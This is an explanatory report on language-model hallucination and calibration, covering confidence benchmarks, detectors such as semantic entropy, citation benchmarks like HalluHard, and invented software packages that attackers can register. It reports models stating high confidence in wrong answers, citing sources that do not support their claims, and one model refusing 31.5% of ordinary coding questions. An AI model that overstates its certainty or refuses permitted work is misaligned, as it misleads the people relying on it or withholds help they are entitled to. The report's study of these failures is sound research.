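A model that gives every answer 70% confidence and gets 70 out of 100 right is perfectly calibrated, but a compliance officer still can't tell which 30 are wrong. She needs confidence scores that separate right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure of this is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Confidence assigned at random scores 0.5 on average, and perfect separation scores 1.

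### Stated confidence in recent models

*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) put 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions to 15 models and asked for a probability with each answer. Some questions were close to unanswerable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026. Guessing at random and stating 25% every time would earn a Brier score of 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about level with a human volunteer who had internet access and one minute per question. Five models did worse than the random guesser, and the worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367 despite being one of the newer ones. (The Brier score also rewards accuracy, so the leaders owe part of their lead to being right more often.)

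*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) reports a test closer to compliance work, in which six models answered 41 questions, three times each, about a synthetic folder of credit memos, fund mandates and committee minutes. Given only the relevant documents, GPT-5.6 Sol stated at least 90% confidence in all 123 of its answers, averaging 98.5%, but only 83% were right. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated. Its answers in the 90–100% band averaged 94.5% confidence, and 94.8% of them were right.

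Sánchez then gave the models the whole folder, including irrelevant documents. When the six models stated a confidence for a wrong answer, it was at least 80% in 72% of cases. The automatic grader had rejected some good answers for their format, and a provisional rescoring lowered the figure to about half. Even at that rate, someone who checked only the answers that the model marked as doubtful would miss many errors.

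Newer models differ widely in how well their stated confidence matches their accuracy. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) had models name the person who wrote a text, which is very hard. Claude Fable 5.2 was right 27% of the time but stated an average confidence of 17.5%, so it was underconfident. When it stated 25% or more, it was right 87% of the time. Only 0.3% of all its answers were both wrong and given with a stated confidence of 80% or more. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was right 5% of the time and stated an average confidence of 43%.

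A model can be badly calibrated and still rank its answers usefully. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra on 100 open conjectures in geometry. The model estimated its chance of success at 62% on average and resolved about 10%, but more often than not it had assigned a higher probability to the conjectures it resolved than to those it didn't. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six frontier models on identifying an author's age. For five of them, stated confidence was either unrelated to correctness or tended to be higher when the model was wrong. Average confidence differed reliably between models, so stated confidence mostly reflected which model had answered.

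The officer therefore can't interpret a stated "95%" without test results for that model on her kind of question. The percentages that the best current models give are informative on some tasks, which counts against the absolute version of the premise. But she would have to ask for them, and a memo normally arrives without any numbers.

### What post-training does to calibration

Post-training tends to make calibration worse. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six open models before and after post-training on multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects, measuring confidence from the probabilities of the answer letters. In the normal chat format, the post-trained models were nearly five percentage points more accurate on average, but their expected calibration error was about 0.16 higher. In Qwen3 30B, for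 example, the error rose from 0.04 to 0.14.

The chat format accounted for a small part of the damage to calibration. To find out why, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed each model the same answer twice, once as its own earlier reply and once as the user's text, and asked how likely it was to be correct. On average, the models were 16 to 27 points more confident in an answer presented as their own, depending on how the researchers asked. This suggests that the officer could get a less overconfident assessment of the memo by pasting it into a new conversation as her own text before asking how reliable it is. Presenting answers as the user's reduced overconfidence in the study but didn't restore the calibration of the original models.

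The grading incentives covered in the previous section are a likely cause of the rest. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) compares small models trained under a range of reward schemes, and reports the most overconfidence when the scheme rewarded only correct answers and less when it also penalised misplaced confidence. Developers can therefore reduce this overconfidence, and Fable 5.2, which is underconfident, shows that a post-trained model need not overstate its chances of being right.

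A model's internal activity may also hold a better estimate of its accuracy than the one it states. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that reads this internal estimate and steers the model's stated confidence to match it. The method substantially lowered calibration error in every model tested. Outsiders can't do this to a commercial model, but they can look for signs of uncertainty in its outputs.

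### Asking again and comparing the answers

One method uses the same idea as the two-answer check in the previous section. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, turned this into a score:

1. Put the same question to the model ten times, with some randomness in its choice of words.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one.
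3. Calculate how widely the answers spread across the groups.

If $p_k$ is the share of answers in group $k$, the spread is

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k.$$

Ten answers that all give the late-filing fee as $250 score zero. If four say $250, three say $200 and three say $500, the score is about 1.09, and the officer should look the fee up. For a longer passage, the researchers split it into separate claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and scored the new answers to those questions.

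Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79 across 30 combinations of models and tasks, meaning it rated a random wrong answer as riskier than a random right one about four times in five. A version that ignored meaning and used only the probability of the wording scored 0.69. Semantic entropy requires the model to generate extra answers, which takes time and money. *Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models using Diversion Decoding* (Abdeen, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2026) describes a cheaper variant that blocks the model's first answer and measures how hard it is to push the model towards another. When asked for the capital of France, the model kept returning to "Paris", even as "Par-ee". When asked which US state was the last to reintroduce alcohol after Prohibition, it switched from Mississippi to Utah after two rejections.

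### Reading token probabilities along the answer

A model's uncertainty about a name or figure may show in its token probabilities even when the finished sentence reads smoothly. Averaging the probabilities over a whole answer can hide that uncertainty among hundreds of easily predicted words. The detector in *HALT* (Shapiro, Taneja and Goel, 2026) therefore processes them in sequence. At each position it records the 20 most likely tokens with their probabilities, then adds five summary figures, such as the rank of the chosen token and any sudden change in certainty. A small neural network reads the sequence forwards and backwards, focuses on the 15% of positions with the strongest signal, and outputs a probability that the answer contains a hallucination. The network was trained on about 60,000 previously labelled responses.

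HALT's results depended heavily on the task. Its AUROC was 0.90 on questions about short passages, 0.65 on conversational questions, and 0.59 on news summaries, the last of which is little better than chance. Semantic entropy averaged 0.79 overall but scored 0.55, 0.78 and 0.47 on the same three sets. A HALT detector works properly only on the model it was built for, although training one for another model takes just minutes.

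Shapiro and colleagues also came close to testing the second premise directly. They trained a classifier on the text of the responses, without the probabilities. It scored 0.62, compared with 0.67 for HALT and about 0.51 for weighted random guessing. The text therefore carries a weak signal, at least for a program trained on tens of thousands of examples. Response length was almost useless, with an AUROC of 0.56.

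### Errors that come out the same every time

Sampling can't expose an error that the model repeats. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method targets arbitrary answers and doesn't cover mistakes that a model learned from its training data. To measure how much this matters, *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) sampled 15 further answers to each question and called an error self-consistent if all 15 had the same wrong meaning as the original. The table gives the AUROC of several detection methods for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on science questions.

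| Method | Errors that vary | Errors that repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Trained reader of the model's internal activity | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| The same, plus a second model's activity | 0.94 | 0.87 |

Semantic entropy did no better than chance at detecting repeated errors in any of the four models studied. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many that repeated. If this trend extends to today's much larger systems, sampling will miss a growing share of the remaining errors.

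Two other studies suggest that such errors are common. *Semantic Energy* (2025) reports that in some datasets, when a model's repeated answers all had the same meaning, they were wrong nearly half the time. *HACK* (2025) looked only at hallucinations where the model had the right answer available, and found that 9% to 43% of them came with high certainty. The outdated tax threshold from the end of the previous section is probably another such error, since the model will tend to give the same figure on every attempt.

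A second model helps because it often makes different mistakes. Llama 3.1 70B repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5 14B repeated an error. But the six frontier models that Sánchez tested tended to fail on the same questions, with an average correlation of 0.43 between pairs, or 0.21 after rescoring. Agreement between two models is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if their errors were independent.

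### How readers respond

Readers without such tools judge by what they can see. In *Credible, Not Always Correct*, Owens, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) collected 153 Reddit accounts, dated January 2023 to January 2026, from people who had used AI for their own legal problems. In 17.3% of the accounts, the writer reported checking the advice independently, for instance against a legal source, a professional or another model. In 19.6% of the threads, the writer asked other Reddit users about the advice while it could still affect what they did. Most accounts mentioned neither.

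Owens and colleagues argue that these users relied on the advice because it looked like a lawyer's work and reassured them. They had turned to the tool because they lacked legal expertise, so they could not judge whether the law was right, but they could judge whether a letter was specific and professional. The figures overstate how many people acted without checking, because some will have checked without mentioning it, and people who post on Reddit are hardly typical clients. The explanation also comes from reading the accounts, and nobody tested it by varying the style of the advice. A trained compliance officer can draw on her own expertise, but professional form is a poor guide for her too, because a model produces it equally well for true and false content.

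*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) summarises two controlled experiments. In one, users overestimated a model's accuracy when they saw its default explanations. In the other, explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while links to sources reduced reliance on wrong ones. But users also tend to trust output with references even if these are invented or irrelevant, according to *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025). That trust typically falls once they check the references and find them wrong.

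*Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) cites experiments in which reliable expressions of doubt improved trust, satisfaction and task accuracy, but hedging in current models only loosely reflects what they know. The effect also depends on how uncertainty is marked. In a large experiment, *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) found that marking it on individual tokens made people agree with the AI more often overall. Marking it on the relations between items led them to click fewer links and run fewer web searches, apparently because they relied on the markings instead of checking. A warning system could therefore make a compliance officer less careful about whatever it fails to mark.

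### Whether the signals can direct the checking

The best objection to the second premise is that a signal with all these flaws can still save work, because the officer could check only the statements that score as risky.

A model's stated confidence, even when imperfect, can help estimate its overall error rate. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) sorted a model's answers into bands by stated confidence and simulated people checking a random sample from each. With 200 checks, the estimate of GPT-5.5's accuracy was typically off by about 2.5 percentage points, compared with 2.8 for plain random sampling. The method is valid even if the confidence is badly calibrated. A firm could use it to decide how far to trust a tool, but not to identify which statement in a particular memo is false.

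The required accuracy depends on the standard she has to meet. Suppose a memo contains 100 statements, ten of them wrong, and she recognizes every error in the statements she checks. (Real reviewers don't, as a later section explains.) She might want 99% of the unchecked statements to be correct, which was her threshold in the previous section. Or she might want a 99% chance that the whole memo contains no missed error, which is closer to what a signature implies and requires her checks to cover 99.9% of the errors. The table shows how many statements she must check under each standard, assuming that the risk scores of right and wrong statements follow bell curves of equal width.

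| AUROC of the signal | Checks so that unchecked statements are 99% correct | Checks for a 99% chance of no missed error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.79 | 88 | 98 |
| 0.90 | 48 | 91 |
| 0.95 | 26 | 80 |

At 0.79, the average for semantic entropy, she saves very little work under either standard. At 0.90, which HALT reached on one of its three sets, she halves her work under the looser standard. A separate model that compares the text with its source can do about as well. Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026) found in *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* that GPT-6 Sol missed 5.9% of unsupported responses and wrongly flagged 28.8% of supported ones. At those rates she would check about 35 statements, and just over 99% of the rest would be correct.

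The objection succeeds where an occasional missed error is tolerable. Under the stricter standard, she would still have to check 80 statements even with a signal that has an AUROC of 0.95, and she would need about 0.99 to halve the work. Errors that the model repeats make that target harder to reach because they tend to score as safe and go unchecked.

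## How hallucination is measured and where models stand

Published hallucination rates for a single model can differ by a factor of nearly a hundred. The news site Aigazine reported that in OpenAI's own tests, on prompts resembling ordinary ChatGPT conversations, about 0.8% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's claims were wrong and 5.8% of its responses contained a major error. Fan and colleagues tested the same model on HalluHard, their February 2026 benchmark. When it had to cite sources from memory, 75.3% of its claims on research questions lacked proper support.

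All three figures can be right because the tests behind them differ in what they count, the difficulty of their questions, their rules about searching and abstaining, and the judges they use. The compliance officer wants to know how many errors to expect in a memo with 20 citations, and she would have to convert any of these rates to estimate that.

### From one citation to a whole memo

Suppose each citation has a probability $p$ of being wrong and the memo contains $n$ of them. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is

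$$P = 1 - (1-p)^n.$$

With a 2% error rate and 20 citations, this is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. The table gives the result for other rates.

| Error rate per item | At least one error in 20 items | At least one error in 100 items |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 10% |
| 0.8% | 15% | 55% |
| 2% | 33% | 87% |
| 5% | 64% | 99% |

By the same formula, a 20-citation memo has a 99% chance of containing no citation errors before anyone checks it if the error rate per citation is about 0.05%, or one in 2,000.

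In practice errors tend to cluster. If nine memos in ten cover familiar law and contain no errors, while the tenth covers an obscure area in which 20% of the citations are wrong, the average is still 2% per citation, or 0.4 errors per memo. But only about 10% of memos contain an error, and those that do contain about four each. With the same average, the share of memos containing an error could range from 2%, if the citations in each memo were all right or all wrong together, to 40%, if no memo contained more than one error. Clustering helps the officer if she can tell which topics are obscure, and it means that one bad citation is a reason to distrust the others in that memo.

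The two OpenAI figures for GPT-5.2 Thinking fit the formula if a typical response contains seven or eight independent claims. If responses contain many more, either the errors cluster or many wrong claims didn't count as major errors.

### Easier tests

Many of the lowest published hallucination rates come from questions about well-documented subjects. Fan's group notes that, even without web search, models in the GPT-5 family get only about 1% of their claims wrong on LongFact, a benchmark that asks for long answers on such subjects. OpenAI's published rates for seven of its models with browsing switched off ranged from 0.8% to 5.9% on the part of LongFact about concepts. On FActScore, which asks for biographies, the same models ranged from 3.7% to 37.7%.

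Search makes short factual questions easy too. In the experiment on scoring rules described earlier, GPT-5 answered 49% of SimpleQA correctly without search. With search, the thinking version reached 95.1%, according to Fan and colleagues. About 3% of the benchmark's answers are probably wrong, so it has little room left to show further improvement.

Summarisation tests do not require the model to recall facts. The model receives a document and writes a summary, and the hallucination rate is the share of summaries containing something the document does not support. Vectara, a company that runs a public leaderboard of this type, replaced its test documents with a larger and harder set to challenge models such as GPT-5 and Grok 4. A rate from such a leaderboard should come with the share of documents the model summarised, since a model can lower its rate by refusing the difficult ones.

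Fan's group argues that these tests partly measure whether a model follows the instruction to stay within the text, which may have little to do with its tendency to hallucinate. Compliance officers still need that skill, because a summary of a customer's file must not include anything that isn't in the file. But a faithful summary of a superseded rule will also get full marks. Compliance work also often requires finding an answer across several documents, which is harder, as GPT-5.6 Sol's errors in Sánchez's test showed.

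### HalluHard

HalluHard comes closer to the officer's situation because it requires a citation for each factual claim and checks whether the source supports it. It has 950 opening questions, 250 each on law, research and medicine and 200 on coding. Most of the legal questions come from Magesh and colleagues' study of legal research tools. The research questions are based on paper abstracts, half from papers with more than 1,000 citations and half from those with 5 to 30. The medical questions are based on published guidelines, such as those NICE writes for the health service in England. A second model writes the user's follow-up questions, and each conversation has three turns.

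The judge is a program that also uses a language model:

1. It picks out individual claims and the sources the model cited for them. The researchers sampled five claims from each response.
2. It searches the web for evidence and opens the full text of the sources, including PDFs.
3. It decides whether the reference is correct and whether the source supports the claim. If either check fails, the claim counts as hallucinated.

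One claim in the paper cited the real SimpleQA paper but described its questions as covering time-sensitive knowledge. SimpleQA required answers that do not change over time, so the claim passed the reference check but failed the content check. An older judging method, SAFE, reads only the snippets that a search engine returns and can easily miss an error like this.

Coding answers rarely cite anything, so the judge assesses each coding response as a whole. It fails the response if the code installs, imports or calls something that doesn't exist, such as a "read_jsonl" function in the Python library pandas. The average across the four subjects therefore mixes a rate per claim with a rate per response. To save money, the researchers ran only 100 questions in each of the first three subjects, but all 200 on coding. The table gives some of the results as percentages.

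| Model | Average | Research | Medicine | Law | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.0 | 84.0 | 85.6 | 44.8 | 25.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 30.2 | 29.6 | 29.2 | 33.0 | 29.0 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 53.8 | 75.3 | 74.0 | 33.5 | 32.2 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking with search | 38.2 | 52.6 | 48.8 | 35.6 | 15.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 61.9 | 84.1 | 85.9 | 46.0 | 31.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 85.1 | 96.9 | 95.3 | 77.3 | 71.0 |

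The high rates without search, such as Opus 4.5's 60%, can include true claims, because a claim counts as hallucinated if its citation doesn't support it. Few careful professionals would require sources to be cited from memory, so the rates with search are more relevant to compliance work. Search cut Opus 4.5's rate by about two-thirds in research and medicine but by only about a quarter in law, where GPT-5.2 Thinking did slightly worse with search than without. In coding, search halved GPT-5.2's rate and slightly raised Opus 4.5's.

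The judge also makes mistakes. Two postgraduate students spent about ten hours labelling more than 120 claims from ten responses to research questions. They agreed on 93.5% of the references and 92.5% of the content decisions. The judge matched their consensus on 97.0% of the references and 87.9% of the content decisions. Disagreement on one content decision in eight could shift a 30% rate by several points, but couldn't turn it into 1%. However, that much disagreement makes the judge useless for confirming that a tool has reached the one-in-2,000 error rate required for the officer's memo.

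### What search leaves behind

Fan and colleagues report reference failures and content failures separately for the research questions. Many claims fail both checks. The last column shows the share of claims that cite a correct reference but still fail, which is the overall rate minus the reference failure rate.

| Model | Reference failures | Content failures | Correct reference, unsupported claim |
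|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% | 45.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 29.5% | 22.6% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 28.1% | 73.8% | 47.2% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking with search | 6.4% | 51.6% | 46.2% |

Search removed most of the bad references, the errors a database lookup would expose. It hardly changed the share of GPT-5.2 Thinking's claims that had a correct reference but weren't supported by it. An officer who checked only that each source existed and matched its citation would catch about a quarter of the unsupported claims from Opus 4.5 with search, and about an eighth of those from GPT-5.2.

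This is partly because many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from the links they found. GPT also cited research papers more often, while Claude tended to cite encyclopaedia-style pages, which are easier to read and probably easier to represent accurately. Fan's group expects better document access and more computing time to reduce these failures.

In the three subjects that require citations, hallucination rates tended to rise as the conversation went on. The model's input for each reply includes its earlier answers, and between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a first answer appeared again later. In coding, rates tended to fall, apparently because those conversations narrowed from building a whole program to fixing one function.

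More reasoning before an answer helped some models. On the legal questions, GPT-5.2's hallucination rate was 46.4% with reasoning off, 28.8% at low effort, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high. Opus 4.5 stayed at about 45% at every setting, and DeepSeek's reasoning model did no better overall than its ordinary one. Reasoning also led to fuller answers, with more claims that could be wrong. GPT-5.2 cited 647 different sources with reasoning off and 920 at high effort.

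### Obscure facts and invented ones

Fan and colleagues also ran an experiment on when models abstain, using 350 short questions. Some were about artworks and research papers that the researchers had made up. Others had the same wording but were about real, obscure items, such as a work in a local gallery or a paper with fewer than 50 citations. The models abstained more often on the made-up items than on the real ones, where they were more likely to guess.

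The researchers suggest that an invented title leaves no trace in the training data, while an obscure one leaves just enough to make a guess worthwhile. That fits the incentive to guess that Kalai and colleagues describe. It also affects how a firm should test a tool before buying it. Asking about a regulation that doesn't exist is a quick test, but a tool can pass it and still guess at one state's late-filing fee. (The legal tool that found an opinion for the nonexistent Judge Wilgarten failed even the easier test.)

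### Separating knowledge from guessing

A model can have a low error rate because it answers many questions correctly or because it often declines to answer. *KGHaluBench* (2026), a benchmark built from a database of linked facts, tested two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, that each described 38.8% of the items correctly. Llama hallucinated on 30.0% of the items and Gemma on 58.7%, because Llama abstained on most of the items it couldn't describe correctly and Gemma almost never did.

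Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, score the two abilities separately. Their benchmark has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, business, health and software. One asks which Privy Council case from 2020 dealt with remoteness of damage in contract law. The model has no search or other tools, and the instructions tell it to answer only if it is confident. Another model then grades each answer as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. If the numbers in these groups are $c$, $p$, $i$ and $a$, the three scores are

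$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{c}{c+p+i+a}, \qquad \text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p+i+a}, \qquad \text{index} = 100\cdot\frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a}.$$

This hallucination rate is unusual because it is the share of wrong answers among only the questions a model fails to answer correctly, rather than among all the answers it gives. Claude 4.5 Haiku had a rate of only 26% at the launch in November 2025, but its accuracy was 16%, so it got about 22% of all questions wrong and gave more wrong answers than right ones.

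The index subtracts wrong answers from right ones, so a model that always abstains scores zero. That score would have ranked fourth among the 36 models in the launch results. Claude 4.1 Opus scored highest, at 4.8.

*AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version of Artificial Analysis' benchmark, omits questions that had become too easy. Gemini 4 Carbon leads with an index of 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. The table compares Fable 5.1, which has the highest accuracy, with Gemini 4 Carbon and two models from the original launch. Some entries are approximate because they are calculated from the published scores.

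| Model | Right | Wrong | Published-style hallucination rate | Wrong as a share of right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high effort (2025) | 39% | 49% | 81% | 56% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku (2025) | 16% | 22% | 26% | 58% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 69% | 24% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 11% | 7% |

Gemini 4 Carbon is probably the better choice for the officer on questions like these. It answers somewhat fewer questions correctly than Fable 5.1 but gives a wrong answer only about a fifth as often. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate on the board, at 4%, but its index is outside the top three, which means it answered no more than about half the questions correctly. A low rate means little alone, as an Artificial Analysis board from shortly before the change of version shows. The lowest rate on that board, 1%, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model that can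 hardly have achieved it by answering many questions correctly.

Gemini 4 Carbon's result is an advance on the four models that Kalai's group tested in February, all of which scored below zero on SimpleQA at the higher penalties. Of Gemini 4 Carbon's answers that were graded right or wrong, about 93% were right, so it would score above zero even with a nine-point penalty. The comparison is loose because the questions differ and Gemini 4 Carbon's instructions stated no penalty. At the 99-point penalty in the officer's example, it would still lose almost four points per question.

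### Whether rates are falling

Hallucination rates have generally fallen as models improved. The top AA-Omniscience index rose from 4.8 in November 2025 to 33 on an Artificial Analysis board from earlier in 2026, then to 44 with GPT-6 Astra, before the harder questions were added. The best accuracy rose from 39% to 57% and then 67%. On HalluHard, larger models within a family hallucinated less, and GPT-5.2's hallucination rate averaged 58.8% without reasoning or search, down from 71.8% for GPT-5.

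Individual releases don't always follow the trend. OpenAI's rate of wrong claims rose from 1.1% for GPT-5 Thinking to 1.5% for GPT-5.1 Thinking, then fell to 0.8% for GPT-5.2. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions without search. It gives more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score is slightly lower. Jackson and colleagues found that models with high general intelligence scores did not reliably have low hallucination rates.

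Developers' own figures are hard to interpret. The launch page for OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists 4.2% on an "internal hallucination benchmark", compared with 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, found that the 4.2% was changed to 2% on launch day and then changed back. OpenAI told her that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points, which is about the size of the figure itself. Two Stanford researchers complained to her that the accompanying technical document didn't give the number of test items.

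The 4.2% may not concern facts about the world. The launch page also describes a test of hallucinations about the model's own capabilities, and reports that Astra was three times less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to misrepresent what it could do. The ratio of 12.2 to 4.2 is close to three, so both passages may refer to the same test.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test of factual accuracy based on conversations that users of earlier models had flagged as containing errors. Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI warns that error rates on this test are much higher than in normal use. But the test also favours any new model that makes different mistakes from the earlier ones, because the conversations were selected for the earlier models' errors.

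The evidence on the newest releases is thinner. Fable 5.2 was cautious in the previous section's authorship test, but that test was about recognising writers. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026. Within hours, developers were complaining that it was unstable and hallucinated more, according to *跑分狂飙，实测翻车，刚发的GPT-6.2暴露了OpenAI的软肋* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 极客公园. It scored 62 on Artificial Analysis' general capability index, behind only Fable 5.2 at 65. First impressions are weak evidence of a higher hallucination rate, though it would not be unusual for hallucination to rise while general scores improve.

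Artificial Analysis now also applies a standard closer to the one a person signing a document has to meet. In its version of a legal benchmark from the AI company Harvey, judges check each finished document against the source files and give no credit to a document with a material hallucination, however good the rest is. Many documents may fail a test like that even if models make far fewer errors per claim. If a current model with search had a tenth of Opus 4.5's 33% hallucination rate on HalluHard's legal questions, and its errors were independent, about half of its memos with 20 cited claims would still contain at least one unsupported claim.

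## How often generated code is wrong

HalluHard counted a coding response as a failure only if it used something that doesn't exist, such as an invented function, but code can also be wrong when everything it uses exists. Sorting errors by how they come to light helps the person responsible for a program, because the way an error comes to light largely determines who has to find it and how late.

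Suppose a rule requires the compliance officer's bank to keep a closed account's records for seven years and then delete them. A developer asks a coding agent, a model that can edit files and run commands as well as produce text, to write the program. The program has to calculate the deletion date from the date the account closed.

A model might write `closed.add_years(7)`. Python's dates have no `add_years` function, so the program stops with an error when it reaches that line. In a language such as Java, the compiler, which translates the code before it runs, would reject the line. Python doesn't check for this in advance, so an invented function in a rarely used part of the program can go unnoticed for months.

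Or the agent might add 7 × 365 days, which ignores leap years. That program runs, but for an account closed on 1 March 2020 it gives 28 February 2027, a day early, so a test that expects 1 March will fail.

The agent might also write five years where the rule requires seven. The program would still run and calculate the dates correctly from that number, and its tests would pass if whoever wrote them also assumed five years. Once in use, it would delete every record between five and seven years old. If accounts close at a steady rate, that is two-sevenths of the records the bank has to keep, and the bank may not notice until an examiner asks for a file that no longer exists. Code can also break a security rule or a coding standard without any obvious sign of failure, for instance by writing customers' account numbers to an unprotected log.

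The invented function resembles a reference failure, since looking it up exposes the error. The five-year limit is closer to a content failure, because nothing in the program looks odd and somebody has to compare the limit with the rule to find the mistake.

### Invented packages

Programmers usually rely on packages, bundles of ready-made code that they download from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Language models' output sometimes includes instructions to install packages that don't exist.

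*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) repeats a study by Spracklen and colleagues of 16 models from 2023 and 2024. In the original study, an average of 5.2% of the packages that commercial models mentioned did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open models. Churilov put the same programming questions to five newer models in April 2026 and collected 199,840 answers. About half the questions came from the forum Stack Overflow, and a language model had written the rest.

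In November, Churilov looked up the suspect names in the live registries, checking each registry by two methods in two rounds at least 12 hours apart. A name counted as invented if all four lookups found nothing, or if somebody had registered it only after the model produced it. The table gives the results as percentages. The last column, calculated from the published refusal rates, leaves out questions that the model refused or answered without usable code.

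| Model | Invented share of package mentions | Share of all answers with an invention | Share of answers with an invention, refusals excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63 | 2.34 | 2.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09 | 2.75 | 3.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77 | 3.39 | 3.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80 | 2.66 | 2.7 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02 | 2.15 | 3.1 |

GPT-5.4-mini has the lowest share across all answers only because it refused 31.5% of the questions. DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model tested, now performs about as well as the commercial models. But the best rate in 2026 is no lower than the best in the original study, GPT-4 Turbo's 3.59%. Churilov didn't test small open models, which may still invent packages at the old rate.

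Every model invented more packages in Python than in JavaScript, the reverse of the earlier result. This may be because a Python package often has one name in the registry and another in code. Programmers install "opencv-python", for example, but write `import cv2`. Because of this mismatch, earlier versions of Churilov's paper counted many correct import names as inventions. They also relied on outdated lists of packages. Fixing these and smaller problems lowered every model's rate by about a fifth.

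The rate also depends heavily on the request. Across the five models, 2.3% to 3.1% of package mentions were invented on the two sets of Stack Overflow questions, compared with 4.8% to 5.4% on the two sets that a model had written. Hillah, Richard and Hasnaoui (2026), in *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code*, call the problem a tail risk. They found almost no invented packages on 189 realistic programming tasks, even though one of their six models was the same Claude Sonnet 4.6.

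In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) saw a similar pattern in a small Llama model that runs on a developer's own hardware. It produced acceptable code within two attempts on all 20 data-engineering requests, but failed on 73% of one set of prompts designed to draw out fake names. A bank's developers might see the higher failure rates when they need something unusual, such as a library for one regulator's filing format.

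These rates probably overstate the problem for current coding agents. The five models Churilov tested are older than today's leading models, and they answered in a single attempt with no access to the package registry. An agent that tries to install an invented package gets an error and can look for the right one.

### When the invented name exists after all

An invented package normally does little harm, because there is nothing to download and the program fails. But if an attacker has registered the name with malicious code, the installation succeeds and the developer runs that code inside the bank's systems, with no error to reveal the mistake.

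All five models invented the same 104 package names, so anyone who registered one could reach users of several companies' products. Churilov suggests that the models learned the names from the same tutorials, which refer to packages informally. More than half of the names differ from a real package's name by one character, so a reviewer could easily overlook them. Asking a second model is not much of a safeguard. In Raj and Sahu's experiment, a larger Llama model also failed on about 84% of the requests that the small Llama model failed on.

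Within about six months, outsiders had registered 25 of the 2,282 names that the models invented in total. At least one of the 25 carried malware, but Churilov did not inspect the contents of most of the others, and defenders also reserve names to keep attackers out. The list of shared names was accidentally public for most of that time. This had no detectable effect on registrations, though only a large effect would have been detectable. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it.

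Checking that a package exists won't catch a name that somebody has already registered. Half of the 179 package names that Raj and Sahu's detector flagged were in the registry. It flagged these because of their names and sparse records, such as a missing link to the source code. These signs aren't proof, since a new, legitimate project can look the same. Hillah and colleagues used a similar method to flag two registered packages, gave each only about a 30% probability of being a problem, and stressed that both might be legitimate. Somebody at the bank still has to decide whether to trust such a package.

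### Code that runs and breaks a rule

Anyone can check a registry to see whether a package exists, but no similar list sets out what a bank's program should do. Errors like the five-year one are therefore much harder to count, and the available figures measure them indirectly.

*An Empirical Study of Generative AI Adoption in Software Engineering* (Giray, Demirörs and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 204 practitioners in 38 countries between May and November 2025. Respondents named incorrect or unreliable output and the effort of validating it among the main problems. Most organisations had no objective measure of quality, so few respondents could have given an error rate for their own code. The paper also reviews earlier research in which tools struggled with project-specific knowledge, such as internal interfaces, business rules and team conventions. A retention period is one such business rule,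 and if nobody puts it in the request, the agent has to guess it or find it in the existing code.

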